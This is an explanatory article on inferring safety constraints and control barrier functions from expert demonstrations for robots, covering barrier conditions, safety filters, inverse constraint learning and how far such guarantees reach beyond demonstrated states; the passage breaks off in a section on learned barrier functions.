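# Safety constraints learned from demonstrations: generalisation to unvisited states and the risk of unconstrained exploration

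## What is a learned safety constraint, and what does a barrier function do?

A safety constraint is a rule about what a machine must avoid. For example, a car must not touch a wall, and a robot arm must not strike the person working beside it. Engineers can write some of these rules directly. A learned safety constraint is one that an algorithm infers from data, usually from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert whose behaviour the designers assume is safe. Researchers in robotics, control theory and machine learning study these methods, and have tested them mainly in simulated control tasks and on small robots.

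Suppose a small wheeled robot watches a human driver steer the same kind of vehicle around a building without ever touching a wall. The robot then has to drive alone on routes the driver did not take. It has only the recordings of the driver, with no map of the walls and no rule against hitting them.

The recordings show no collisions, so they contain no examples of what the robot has to avoid. A stretch of floor that is missing from them may lie behind a wall, or the driver may simply have had no reason to go there. The robot could find out by trying to drive there, but it would hit any wall in the way.

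Learning a constraint is worthwhile when the rule is hard to state. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the example of tailgating, which drivers can avoid far more easily than they can define. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe highway merging, where a gap between cars that is acceptable in slow, dense traffic is too short at high speed in bad weather.

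### States, actions and constraints

The state s is the list of quantities that describe the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position, heading and speed. An action a is a command such as "accelerate" or "turn left", and the dynamics are the rule f that gives the next state, s′ = f(s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A rollout is a run of a policy to see where it leads, whether in the world, in a simulator or in a learned model.

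A reward is a number that scores each step, for instance by progress towards a goal. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible over time. A constraint limits what the policy may do on the way. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, each step also carries a cost c, and the policy has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε.

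Here E is an average over rollouts, γ is a factor below one that makes later steps count less, and ε is the highest average cost the designer will tolerate. If a collision has a cost of 1 and we ignore γ, a policy that crashes once in two hundred rollouts has an average cost of 0.005, which satisfies the constraint when ε = 0.01. When ε = 0, the policy must never crash. Researchers call the first a soft constraint and the second a hard constraint. Barrier functions are used for hard constraints and apply at every step.

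### Failure, and the states that lead to it

The failure set contains the states that are themselves harmful, which for the robot are those in which it touches a wall. Checking that the current state is outside this set is not enough to stay out of it. Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from a wall, heads straight for it at 2 m/s, cannot steer, and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². Its shortest stopping distance is v²/2, or 2 m, so it will crash even though it has not yet touched the wall. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as the possibility that an action that breaks no rule now can put the system in a state from which no later action can save it.

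*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a driver in a forest. The trees are the failure set. At some positions and speeds, the car hasn't hit a tree but can no longer avoid one. Control theorists call these states, together with the failure set, the backward reachable tube of the failure set. The tube's size depends on the car's dynamics, so better brakes shrink it but leave the failure set unchanged.

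A method that guarantees safety therefore has to certify a safe set, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of states that contains no failure state and in which some sequence of actions can always keep the system. A controller that keeps the system inside makes the set forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The paper's running example is a model car on a race track, with a state of five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The paper shows the car's largest possible safe set as separate slices for different speeds, because a position that is safe at low speed may be unsafe at full speed.

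*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a similar pair of sets. One is a geometric set, such as all positions in which two vehicles keep a minimum distance, and a designer can often write it down directly. The other is the set a method can certify after accounting for the dynamics.

### The barrier condition

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state: positive in the safe set, negative outside it and zero on the edge. The number works as a safety margin. In discrete time, where the system moves in steps, the barrier condition is

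h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The left side is the change in the margin over one step. On the right, α is an increasing function chosen by the designer, with α(0) = 0, and α(h(s)) is the largest drop the condition allows. Far inside the safe set, h is large, so the margin may fall a lot in one step. The allowed drop shrinks towards the edge of the set, where it is zero. Outside the set, h is negative, so the right side is positive and the margin has to grow.

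A function h that satisfies these sign rules is a control barrier function (CBF) only if, in every state of the safe set, at least one available action meets the condition. Whether such an action exists depends on the robot's dynamics. A function can correctly separate safe states from unsafe ones even if the robot cannot brake or steer well enough to stay in the safe set.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in a set exactly when its motion does not carry it outwards at any point on the boundary. His condition applies only at the boundary. Some later versions also applied inside the set, but they did not allow h to fall anywhere, which would stop a robot from ever approaching a wall. The modern condition lets h fall at a limited rate. *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for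 Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath, 2017) developed the step-by-step version and applied it to a two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles.

### A robot and a wall

Let x be the robot's distance from a wall in metres, and let each action set how far it moves in the next step. If h(x) = x and α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes h(s′) ≥ 0.5h(s), so the robot may move at most half the remaining distance towards the wall in one step.

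| Margin now (m) | Smallest margin allowed after one step (m) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.1 |

For the last row, suppose the wall is a painted line and the robot has skidded 0.2 m past it. α(h) is then −0.1, so the margin must rise by at least 0.1, to −0.1 or higher. Ames and colleagues stress that this behaviour is useful in practice because noise and modelling errors do push real systems out of their safe sets, and the condition draws them back.

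If the robot starts 2 m from the wall and each step can at most halve its distance, it is still at least 2 × 0.5ᵏ metres away after k steps. That lower bound is about 2 mm after ten steps and never falls below zero. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves the general case in two lines using the same recursion. If each margin is at least γ times the previous one, with γ between 0 and 1, a margin that starts at or above zero never becomes negative.

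The slope of α sets how cautiously the robot approaches the wall. With α(h) = 0.1h, a robot at 2 m may come no closer than 1.8 m in the next step. With α(h) = h, it may go straight to the wall and stop there. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) treats this slope as an adjustable parameter. A low value gives early, gentle corrections, and a value near 1 leaves the original controller alone until the last moment. A slope above 1 breaks the guarantee in discrete time. With α(h) = 1.5h, a robot at 2 m could move 3 m in one step and end 1 m beyond the wall. The paper's definition prevents this by capping the allowed drop at h.

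A safety filter applies the barrier condition to actions proposed by another controller, which need not be designed for safety. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that checks whether the proposed action keeps the system safe, a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, and a rule for when to intervene. A simple filter switches to the fallback at the edge of the safe set, which can make a robot jerk back and forth if its controller keeps steering it out of the set. A CBF filter instead solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find which of the actions that meet the barrier condition is closest to the proposed one.

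When the robot is 2 m from the wall, the filter leaves a proposed advance of 0.6 m unchanged and reduces one of 1.5 m to 1 m. If the robot is already 0.2 m over the line and its controller proposes no movement, the filter moves it back 0.1 m.

For many continuous-time systems, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly. Agrawal and Sreenath found that the discrete-time version is generally a harder, nonlinear problem. It can still be solved quickly in favourable cases. On an electric motor with linear dynamics, the filter that Wabersich and colleagues built needed at most 28 microseconds of the 150 available per step. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out that the usual filter minimises its current correction and ignores the later corrections that this choice will force.

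In the wall example, actions set the robot's next position directly, whereas motors and brakes usually change acceleration. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this complication for position and altitude limits. The earlier robot at 1.5 m and 2 m/s could not stop in time, yet h(x) = x = 1.5 classes it as safe. A better choice is h(x, v) = x − v²/2, the distance left after full braking, which gives −0.5 and correctly places the robot outside the safe set. Full braking also keeps x − v²/2 constant until the robot stops, so from any state where the value is positive, there is an action that preserves it.

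Everything above takes h as given, and the guarantee depends on h being correct. If h is positive at some point inside a wall, the filter will let the robot drive there with every inequality satisfied. An engineer who knows where the walls are can prevent this error, but an algorithm that has only the driver's recordings must infer the signs of h from them. Several families of methods offer a starting point.

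### What algorithms infer from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. It starts with a guess, trains a policy to maximise that reward, and compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's. It then adjusts the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores better and the policy's worse, and trains again. In the maximum-entropy version, which Liu and colleagues count among the most studied, the policy keeps some randomness in its choices, which allows for experts who sometimes choose a good action instead of the best one. For the robot, IRL would assign walls a low reward, but a large enough reward on the far side could outweigh it.

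Inverse constraint learning (ICL) starts from a reward that the designer supplies and infers the constraints the expert obeys while pursuing it. If the driver wants to reach the end of the corridor quickly but takes a detour, something must rule out the direct route. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) states that a high-reward path the expert did not take must contain a violation. Liu and colleagues show the procedure on a grid. With no constraint, the trained policy goes straight from start to goal. The expert did not, so the algorithm forbids a region on that path and trains again. The new policy takes another shortcut, the algorithm forbids part of that too, and this repeats until the policy matches the expert's behaviour. When the inner training uses reinforcement learning, the method is called inverse constrained reinforcement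 learning (ICRL).

The set of forbidden cells that ICL infers is seldom the only one that can explain the expert's detour. Forbidding every cell the expert did not visit explains it perfectly, but prevents the robot from going anywhere new. Most methods therefore add a preference for few or simple constraints. They also depend heavily on the supplied reward. Yang and Sibai note that if an expert strays from the assumed objective for reasons unrelated to safety, the algorithm can mark harmless states as forbidden. For example, if a driver swings wide to read a noticeboard, the algorithm may forbid the stretch of road the driver avoided.

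Adversarial imitation learning trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The algorithm runs the current policy, records its states and actions, and labels them 0 and the expert's 1. It updates the discriminator on both sets, then rewards the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as likely to be the expert's. One common reward, given as an example in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), is −ln(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to "expert". This reward is about 0.1 when D = 0.1 and about 2.3 when D = 0.9. Because the algorithm repeats these steps, the policy has to act many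 times before it is fully trained.

Recordings often show the states an expert visited but not the actions it took. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, handle this case by giving the discriminator pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. With either input, the discriminator scores resemblance to the expert and has no separate measure of harm. A collision and a clumsy but harmless turn both lower the score because experts do neither.

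Each family can produce a barrier function. Yang and Sibai use ICL to label states as safe or unsafe and then fit h to the labels. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) builds h into the discriminator, so that distinguishing expert from learner and safe from unsafe becomes a single task.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

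Papers in this field often report that a learned constraint works against unseen dangers, but "unseen" can refer to three situations that differ greatly in difficulty.

A state counts as unvisited if the expert never went there, even if the learner did during its own rollouts. In the simulated maze that Vishwakarma and colleagues use for training, the horizontal walls change position at random, and the robot can run into them while it practises. Contact with a wall can therefore be common in the learner's data even if no demonstration contains it.

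A state may also be absent from all the training data, including the learner's own. For the test, the same researchers place a vertical wall in the middle of the maze, a layout that never occurred in training. The value of h at this wall therefore depends on how h generalises from what it learned elsewhere. How new the wall is depends on the discriminator's inputs, which are the robot's coordinates x and y and a number indicating whether the map cell beneath the robot is occupied. Although the layout is new, the "occupied" value can occur at any wall in training.

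Finally, the features the learner receives may lack the information needed to identify the danger. Without the occupancy number, a free spot and a blocked spot with the same coordinates give identical inputs, so any function of those inputs must return the same h for both, however many collisions the training data include.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this last situation on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The training data included overheated wax, labelled as such with the help of an infrared camera, so the danger was well represented. A safety filter that received only ordinary camera images still failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also received infrared images lifted it in time in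 every trial. A simple classifier labelled 87% of the ordinary images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

A second task showed that a sensor can detect a failure without showing that it is about to happen. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. Camera images show a spill clearly once it has happened, but they do not show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this error occurred for one sequence. For the wax, Kim and colleagues used infrared images during training and the ordinary camera alone afterwards, which made the arm safer but also more cautious.

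## What can safe demonstrations reveal about states the expert never visited?

A safe demonstration shows that every state the expert visited is safe. It also gives indirect evidence about states the expert never visited. If a more rewarding path existed and the expert did not take it, something on that path was probably forbidden.

A learner can use the direct evidence by assuming only that the expert behaves safely. To use the indirect evidence, it needs information about what the expert wanted, which other paths the dynamics allowed, and how reliably the expert picks the best one.

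### A refused shortcut

In a simple example, a robot moves around a floor divided into three rows of cells, A to C, and four columns. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, and its only aim is to reach its destination in as few moves as possible. The expert starts at B1 and has to reach B4. The straight route through B2 and B3 takes three moves, but the expert goes up to row A, along it and back down, which takes five.

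| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| B | safe (start) | suspect | suspect | safe (goal) |
| C | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |

The six cells on the expert's path are safe. The straight route through B2 and B3 is shorter, so at least one of those cells must be forbidden, but the recording does not show which. The route along row C takes five moves, the same as the expert's, so the expert's choice does not show whether row C is safe.

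Each of the twelve cells could be allowed or forbidden, which gives 4,096 possible sets of forbidden cells. The six safe cells reduce these to 64. The refused shortcut rules out the 16 sets in which B2 and B3 are both allowed, leaving 48.

Suppose the expert makes another trip, from A2 to C2. Going straight down through B2 would take two moves, but the expert goes round through column 1, which takes four. B2 is the only unvisited cell on the shorter route, so it must be forbidden. The trip also shows that C1 and C2 are safe. But B2 alone now explains the first detour too, so there is no longer any evidence against B3. B3, C3 and C4 remain undetermined, which leaves eight possible sets of forbidden cells.

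*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) formalises this sorting for state-action pairs. An action is consistent with the constraint if the expert takes it, violates the constraint if the expert avoids it although it would bring more reward, and is otherwise "non-critical", adding nothing to the constraint. The paper's informal explanation also counts a different route with equal reward as a violation, which would forbid row C. That would follow only if the expert would otherwise use every equally good route, which the formal condition does not assume.

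### Sampling the cheaper routes

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned the refused-shortcut argument into an algorithm for continuous motion. The expert tries to minimise an objective, such as the length of the trajectory. The learner knows this objective, the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal of each task.

For each demonstration, the algorithm considers the trajectories that join the same start and goal, obey the dynamics and have a lower cost. If the expert is optimal, each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere. There are infinitely many, so the algorithm samples them using hit-and-run sampling. Starting from one trajectory, it picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance that keeps the cost below the demonstration's, records the new trajectory and repeats.

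It then divides the space into cells z and looks for a function O, with O(z) = 1 for a forbidden cell and 0 for an allowed one, such that

- Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration, and
- Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory.

Usually many such functions exist. To find which cells are certainly forbidden, the algorithm assumes one cell at a time is allowed and solves the problem again. If there is no solution, every such function forbids that cell. In the example above, allowing B2 would leave the detour from A2 to C2 unexplained.

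A long trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the task objective is weak evidence about which states are forbidden, because the violation could be anywhere along it. Chou and colleagues therefore also change short stretches of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If a better-scoring trajectory differs from the demonstration in only one state, that state must be the forbidden one.

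The argument was tested on a 25-cell grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where diagonal moves were also allowed. Before any demonstration, about 33.6 million sets of forbidden cells were possible.

| Demonstrations | Sets left, using visited cells only | Sets left, using refused routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations could not distinguish the last three sets. They differ in two cells, and no task on this grid has a shorter route that passes through just one of those cells.

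The paper also proves that if the system moves at most Δx in one step, no learner can identify a forbidden state with certainty unless it lies within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region. To conclude that one state on a trajectory that outperforms the demonstration is forbidden, the learner must know that all the others are safe, so the system must have been outside the region one step earlier. If a robot moves 10 cm per step, for example, the learner can identify at most the outer 10 cm of a wall. In continuous time, it can identify only the boundary itself.

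A complete shell of that thickness would still stop the robot, which cannot jump over it, but demonstrations seldom reveal the whole shell. Where the forbidden region has a long straight edge, any shorter path that crosses it does so at more than one state, so the learner cannot conclude that any particular state there is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues call their estimate of the forbidden region conservative because the estimate never includes an allowed state, provided the true region is at least one step thick. They also report that the estimate tends to be much smaller than the true region. A robot that treated everything outside the estimate as free could therefore drive into a real obstacle.

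Demonstrations can reveal much more about unvisited states if the algorithm learns constraints on well-chosen features. In one test, a robot crossed hilly ground on which it would slip wherever the slope reached 0.05. The algorithm received a map of slopes and learned a constraint on slope instead of position. It recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration, which was enough to classify every hillside on the map as safe or unsafe, visited or not. This works because slope alone determines whether the robot slips. If ice also mattered, the same rule would misclassify gentle icy slopes as safe.

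### Extrapolating from an assumed shape

On a grid, a learner can be sure a cell is safe only if the expert visited it. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) removed this restriction by assuming a shape for the constraint and learning its parameters.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup, and the designer knows that the allowed tilts form a single interval. The expert tilts the cup to −10° in one demonstration and to 15° in another. All tilts in between must then be safe, including any that the expert skipped. If a movement that better meets the task objective differs from a demonstration only by reaching 20°, then 20° is forbidden, and so is every tilt above it. Tilts between 15° and 20° remain uncertain.

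For more complicated shapes, the algorithm assumes that a given state is forbidden and checks whether any parameters fit the data. If none do, the state is certainly safe. It then assumes that the state is allowed, and if no parameters fit, the state is certainly unsafe. If some parameters fit under each assumption, the algorithm returns "unsure".

The researchers applied this to a simulated arm whose hand had to stay within limits on three position coordinates and three angles. With seven optimal demonstrations, the algorithm was right about every state it marked as certainly safe or unsafe. In a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on three rotation speeds exactly. The researchers had chosen these demonstrations to be informative. Random demonstrations also worked in a simpler test, but more were needed.

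These guarantees require a shape flexible enough to describe the real constraint. In another test, the forbidden region was U-shaped and took three boxes to describe, and the algorithm added a box only when fewer could not fit the demonstrations. Two boxes fitted the first two demonstrations, but with them the algorithm classified some allowed states as certainly unsafe. They could not fit a third demonstration, so the algorithm added the third box, which removed the error. The paper points out that data alone can never show that there are enough boxes, because part of the constraint may not have affected any demonstration.

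For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network on the same safe and unsafe trajectories. It was less accurate in the arm tests, which they attribute to its finding only one constraint that roughly fits the data, whereas their method takes into account every constraint that fits exactly. A learned barrier function has a similar weakness because it gives h a sign at every state, even where the demonstrations are consistent with either sign.

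Later work still uses the refused-route argument. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) learns constraints for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language by sampling trajectories that score better on the task objective than the demonstrations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) generates higher-reward alternatives close to the demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses where the next demonstration should start and end so that the expert will probably pass near the edge of the forbidden region.

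### Why "forbid everything else" also fits

Because forbidding every unvisited state always fits the demonstrations, the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer.

The difficulty is especially clear in Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert chooses among the allowed trajectories at random but favours rewarding ones. The probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

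P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R over all allowed trajectories. Forbidding a cell removes trajectories from Z and makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint by this measure removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration.

In the earlier example of the trip from B1 to B4, suppose that the only routes are the straight one and the detours through rows A and C. Each move has a reward of −1, so the straight route totals −3 and each detour −5. The model then predicts the straight route on 79% of trips and each detour on just under 11%.

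If every recorded trip goes through row A, forbidding B2 raises the probability of each trip from 11% to 50%. Forbidding a cell in row C as well raises it to 100%. Maximum likelihood estimation therefore infers that row C is forbidden, although the expert may have taken row A out of habit when the route through row C was equally good.

Scobee and Sastry considered penalising large sets of constraints, which is how Liu and colleagues present the method. But the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of cells, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm instead adds one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability. They prove that the resulting set removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

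The algorithm stops when another constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of predicted and recorded behaviour by less than a set threshold. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. In the three-route example, it starts at 2.24, falls to 0.69 when B2 is put off limits, and reaches zero when row C is too. A threshold of 1 would accept the constraint on B2, which reduces the divergence by 1.55, and reject the one on row C. The threshold of 0.1 used in the experiments would accept both. The preference for few constraints therefore comes from the designer's threshold, and the data cannot show whether that preference is right.

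If half the recorded trips went through row C, forbidding B2 would explain them all, and the algorithm would then stop. More varied demonstrations help in the same way in the paper's simulated 81-cell grid, where false constraints became rarer as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, predictions matched the data closely, but many inferred constraints were false.

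The algorithm also missed a real constraint on that grid, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so an expert would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban. In a new task with a goal in the top left, the move would be useful, and the learned constraint would allow it.

In one test, the researchers used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle and divided the floor into one-foot squares. They had learned the walkers' ordinary preferences from recordings without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle and marked enough of the squares it covered to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three clear squares.

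### Demonstrations from several tasks

Demonstrations of many tasks can reveal more about a shared constraint than demonstrations of one, just as a courier who delivers parcels all over a building reveals more about its walls than one who repeats a single route. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this to narrow the set of possible constraints, with experts who pursue different known rewards but obey the same constraint.

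They set up the problem as a game between two parts of the algorithm. One part trains policies to collect reward under the current constraint. The other looks for a constraint c that penalises those policies much more than the experts. With K tasks, the game is

max over c, min over π¹…πᴷ, max over λ ≥ 0 of Σₖ [J(πₑᵏ, rᵏ − λᵏc) − J(πᵏ, rᵏ − λᵏc)].

J(π, f) is the total of f that policy π collects on average, πₑᵏ is the expert for task k, and λᵏ weights the constraint against that task's reward. The algorithm alternates between training all K policies and updating c on their combined data.

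With only one task, this game can also end in forbidding everything the expert didn't visit. If training keeps some randomness in the policy, the policy will sometimes visit every state it can reach, so the constraint that best separates it from the expert forbids all the states the expert missed. This is harder with several tasks, because the constraint has to allow every state that any of the experts visits. In the twelve-cell example, a delivery along row C would show that the row is allowed. A trip from A3 to C3 would show whether B3 is allowed, because the expert would either drive straight through it or take a detour.

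Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can identify the constraint exactly if it has as many independent optimal experts as there are pairs of states and actions, and the constraint actually limits each expert. For twelve cells and four actions, that means 48 experts. They regard such a wide range of tasks as unrealistic and also prove a weaker guarantee. If past and future tasks come from the same distribution, and the learner sees enough of them, its policies will on average be nearly as safe and as rewarding as the experts'. An unusual task can still lead into a region where the learned constraint is wrong.

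The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a safety cost for doing so. A network that learned from one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs, by averaging them or taking the maximum, also failed. A single network that learned from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and its policies matched the experts' performance and safety.

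Qadri and colleagues note that many ICL algorithms can be seen as solving this game. The game's solution can also depend on the robot's dynamics, which matters when a different robot uses the constraint.

### When the reward is unknown

All the methods so far need to know the expert's reward, because many combinations of reward and constraint produce the same behaviour (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). For example, a driver may avoid a road because a rule forbids it or because the road is unpleasant.

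An active constraint can also hide how strong a preference is. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, one of which the expert may use at most three quarters of the time. Once the expert reaches that limit, raising the reward for that action does not change the expert's behaviour. Similarly, a driver who stays exactly at the speed limit might want to go slightly faster or much faster.

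*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), a method that needs only demonstrations from safe experts, whatever those experts were trying to do. It relies on the fact that a mixture of safe behaviours is safe, so it does not have to infer constraints from shortcuts the experts refused.

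Let J(π) be the average safety cost of a policy π and ξ the unknown limit. If J(π₁) ≤ ξ and J(π₂) ≤ ξ, then a robot that follows π₁ on a fraction p of its trips and π₂ on the rest has an average cost of pJ(π₁) + (1 − p)J(π₂), which is also at most ξ. This result applies to mixing whole trips, not to averaging positions. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another on the right, the robot can choose a side at random before each trip, but it cannot average the two paths because the result would go through the tree.

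CoCoRL describes each policy by its total for each feature in a list and assumes that safety costs are weighted sums of these totals. Suppose one expert spends four seconds per trip above the speed limit and never gets close to another car, while a second never speeds but spends four seconds close to another car. An even mixture of the two averages two seconds of each, so any policy with those averages is also safe.

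The demonstrations don't determine whether a policy with three seconds of each is safe. Both experts satisfy a limit of four seconds in total, which the new policy would break, but they also satisfy a limit of four seconds of each, which it would meet. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for every policy outside the mixtures of the experts, some choice of rewards and constraints makes all the experts optimal and that policy unsafe. No method can therefore certify such a policy as safe without further assumptions.

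Kim and colleagues object that this leaves the learner replaying old behaviour, which may be very poor on a new task. On a grid where the features count how often the robot takes each action in each cell, they are right that nothing new becomes available, because a mixture can only visit cells that some expert visited. In Lindner and colleagues' grid experiments, CoCoRL performed exactly as well as a program that reused the best stored expert policy, as long as the dynamics stayed the same.

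With more general features, a policy can enter unvisited states and still have the same feature totals as a mixture of expert policies. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. Its policies stayed safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the optimiser found no policy within the mixtures, the car used a default controller that stood still before the junction. Safety in unvisited states here depends on the listed features capturing everything relevant to the constraint.

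### Imperfect experts

CoCoRL's safety guarantee holds even when the expert performs poorly, because a clumsy expert can still show which states are safe. Such demonstrations may, however, leave CoCoRL with fewer useful mixtures. An unsafe expert is a greater problem. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so a single drive across a forbidden cell stops it from learning that the cell is forbidden.

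The refused-shortcut argument is far more fragile, because if the expert overlooked the shortcut, the learner will forbid something harmless. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) predicts this behaviour in its own method, which would find other constraints that make the poor demonstrations optimal.

Wrongly forbidding a safe cell can lead the learner to miss a dangerous one. Suppose that in the twelve-cell example only B3 is forbidden. The expert's first detour is then necessary, but on the trip from A2 to C2 the expert goes round B2 out of habit. The learner concludes that B2 is forbidden. A ban on B2 would also explain the first detour, so a learner that prefers few constraints leaves B3 open. On a later trip from A3 to C3, the robot drives into B3.

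Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect experts by assuming that a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the optimum. The learner then infers that a trajectory is unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the expert may take up to twice as many moves as necessary. The learner therefore infers nothing from the four-move detour around B2, because the two-move route is not shorter than 4/2. This prevents the false conclusion about B2, but it also discards the useful evidence from the first detour, because the three-move route is longer than 5/2.

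The paper also reports testing a softer version of the algorithm on recordings of people steering a simulated car. This version treated routes with a cost below 90% of the human's as certainly unsafe, and gave those between 90% and 100% a probability of being unsafe that fell as their cost rose. Of all the paper's experiments, this one produced the learned map with the largest error.

Random mistakes do less harm than habits because they differ from one demonstration to the next. Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions in two single-task tests. The algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policies earned more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe. A habit repeats in every demonstration. If a driver always chooses row A over the equally short row C, a thousand more trips will only make row C look more likely to be forbidden.

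Demonstrations from experts with different habits can help distinguish habits from constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers shared constraints and individual preferences together from experts who pursue different objectives. If only one driver avoids row C, the others' trips can show that it is safe, but a habit that all the drivers share still looks like a rule.

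Overcautious experts create the same ambiguity. A driver who stays a metre from every wall may be obeying a one-metre rule, or may be leaving extra room under a rule that requires only 20 cm. A learner that infers the wider margin will keep the robot safe near walls but may stop it from using a narrow doorway.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result for rewards. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward if the learner knows nothing about how the person turns goals into actions. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this. Someone who always chooses the best action for a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it, and the two explanations are about equally simple. The result holds even if the learner knows what the person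 would do in every state, so more recordings cannot help. To tell the nervous driver from one who follows the one-metre rule, the learner needs information beyond the demonstrations, such as the driver's account of the rule.

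## How far beyond the demonstrated states does a barrier's guarantee reach?

A learner can extend a safe demonstration to nearby unvisited states without knowing what the expert wanted, provided that it knows the dynamics and that the barrier function h changes slowly. If h is clearly positive at a state the expert visited, it must still be positive a short distance away. Robey and colleagues used this idea to prove a theorem about learned control barrier functions. The theorem guarantees safety in a band around the demonstrations but does not cover states outside it.

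### Fencing in the demonstrations

The method assumes dynamics of the form ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a, where ṡ is the rate at which the state changes. Each data point pairs a state sᵢ with the action aᵢ the expert took there.

The designer draws a ball of radius ε around every expert state, and together the balls make up the covered region D. The expert states therefore form an ε-net of D, meaning that every state in D lies within ε of an expert state.

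D must not contain any failure states. If the expert passed 5 cm from a wall, the designer has to choose an ε below 5 cm or leave that data point out. The demonstrations cannot confirm that D is free of failure states, because a thin post could stand between two recorded paths. The theorem assumes that D is safe and shows that the system can stay inside part of it.

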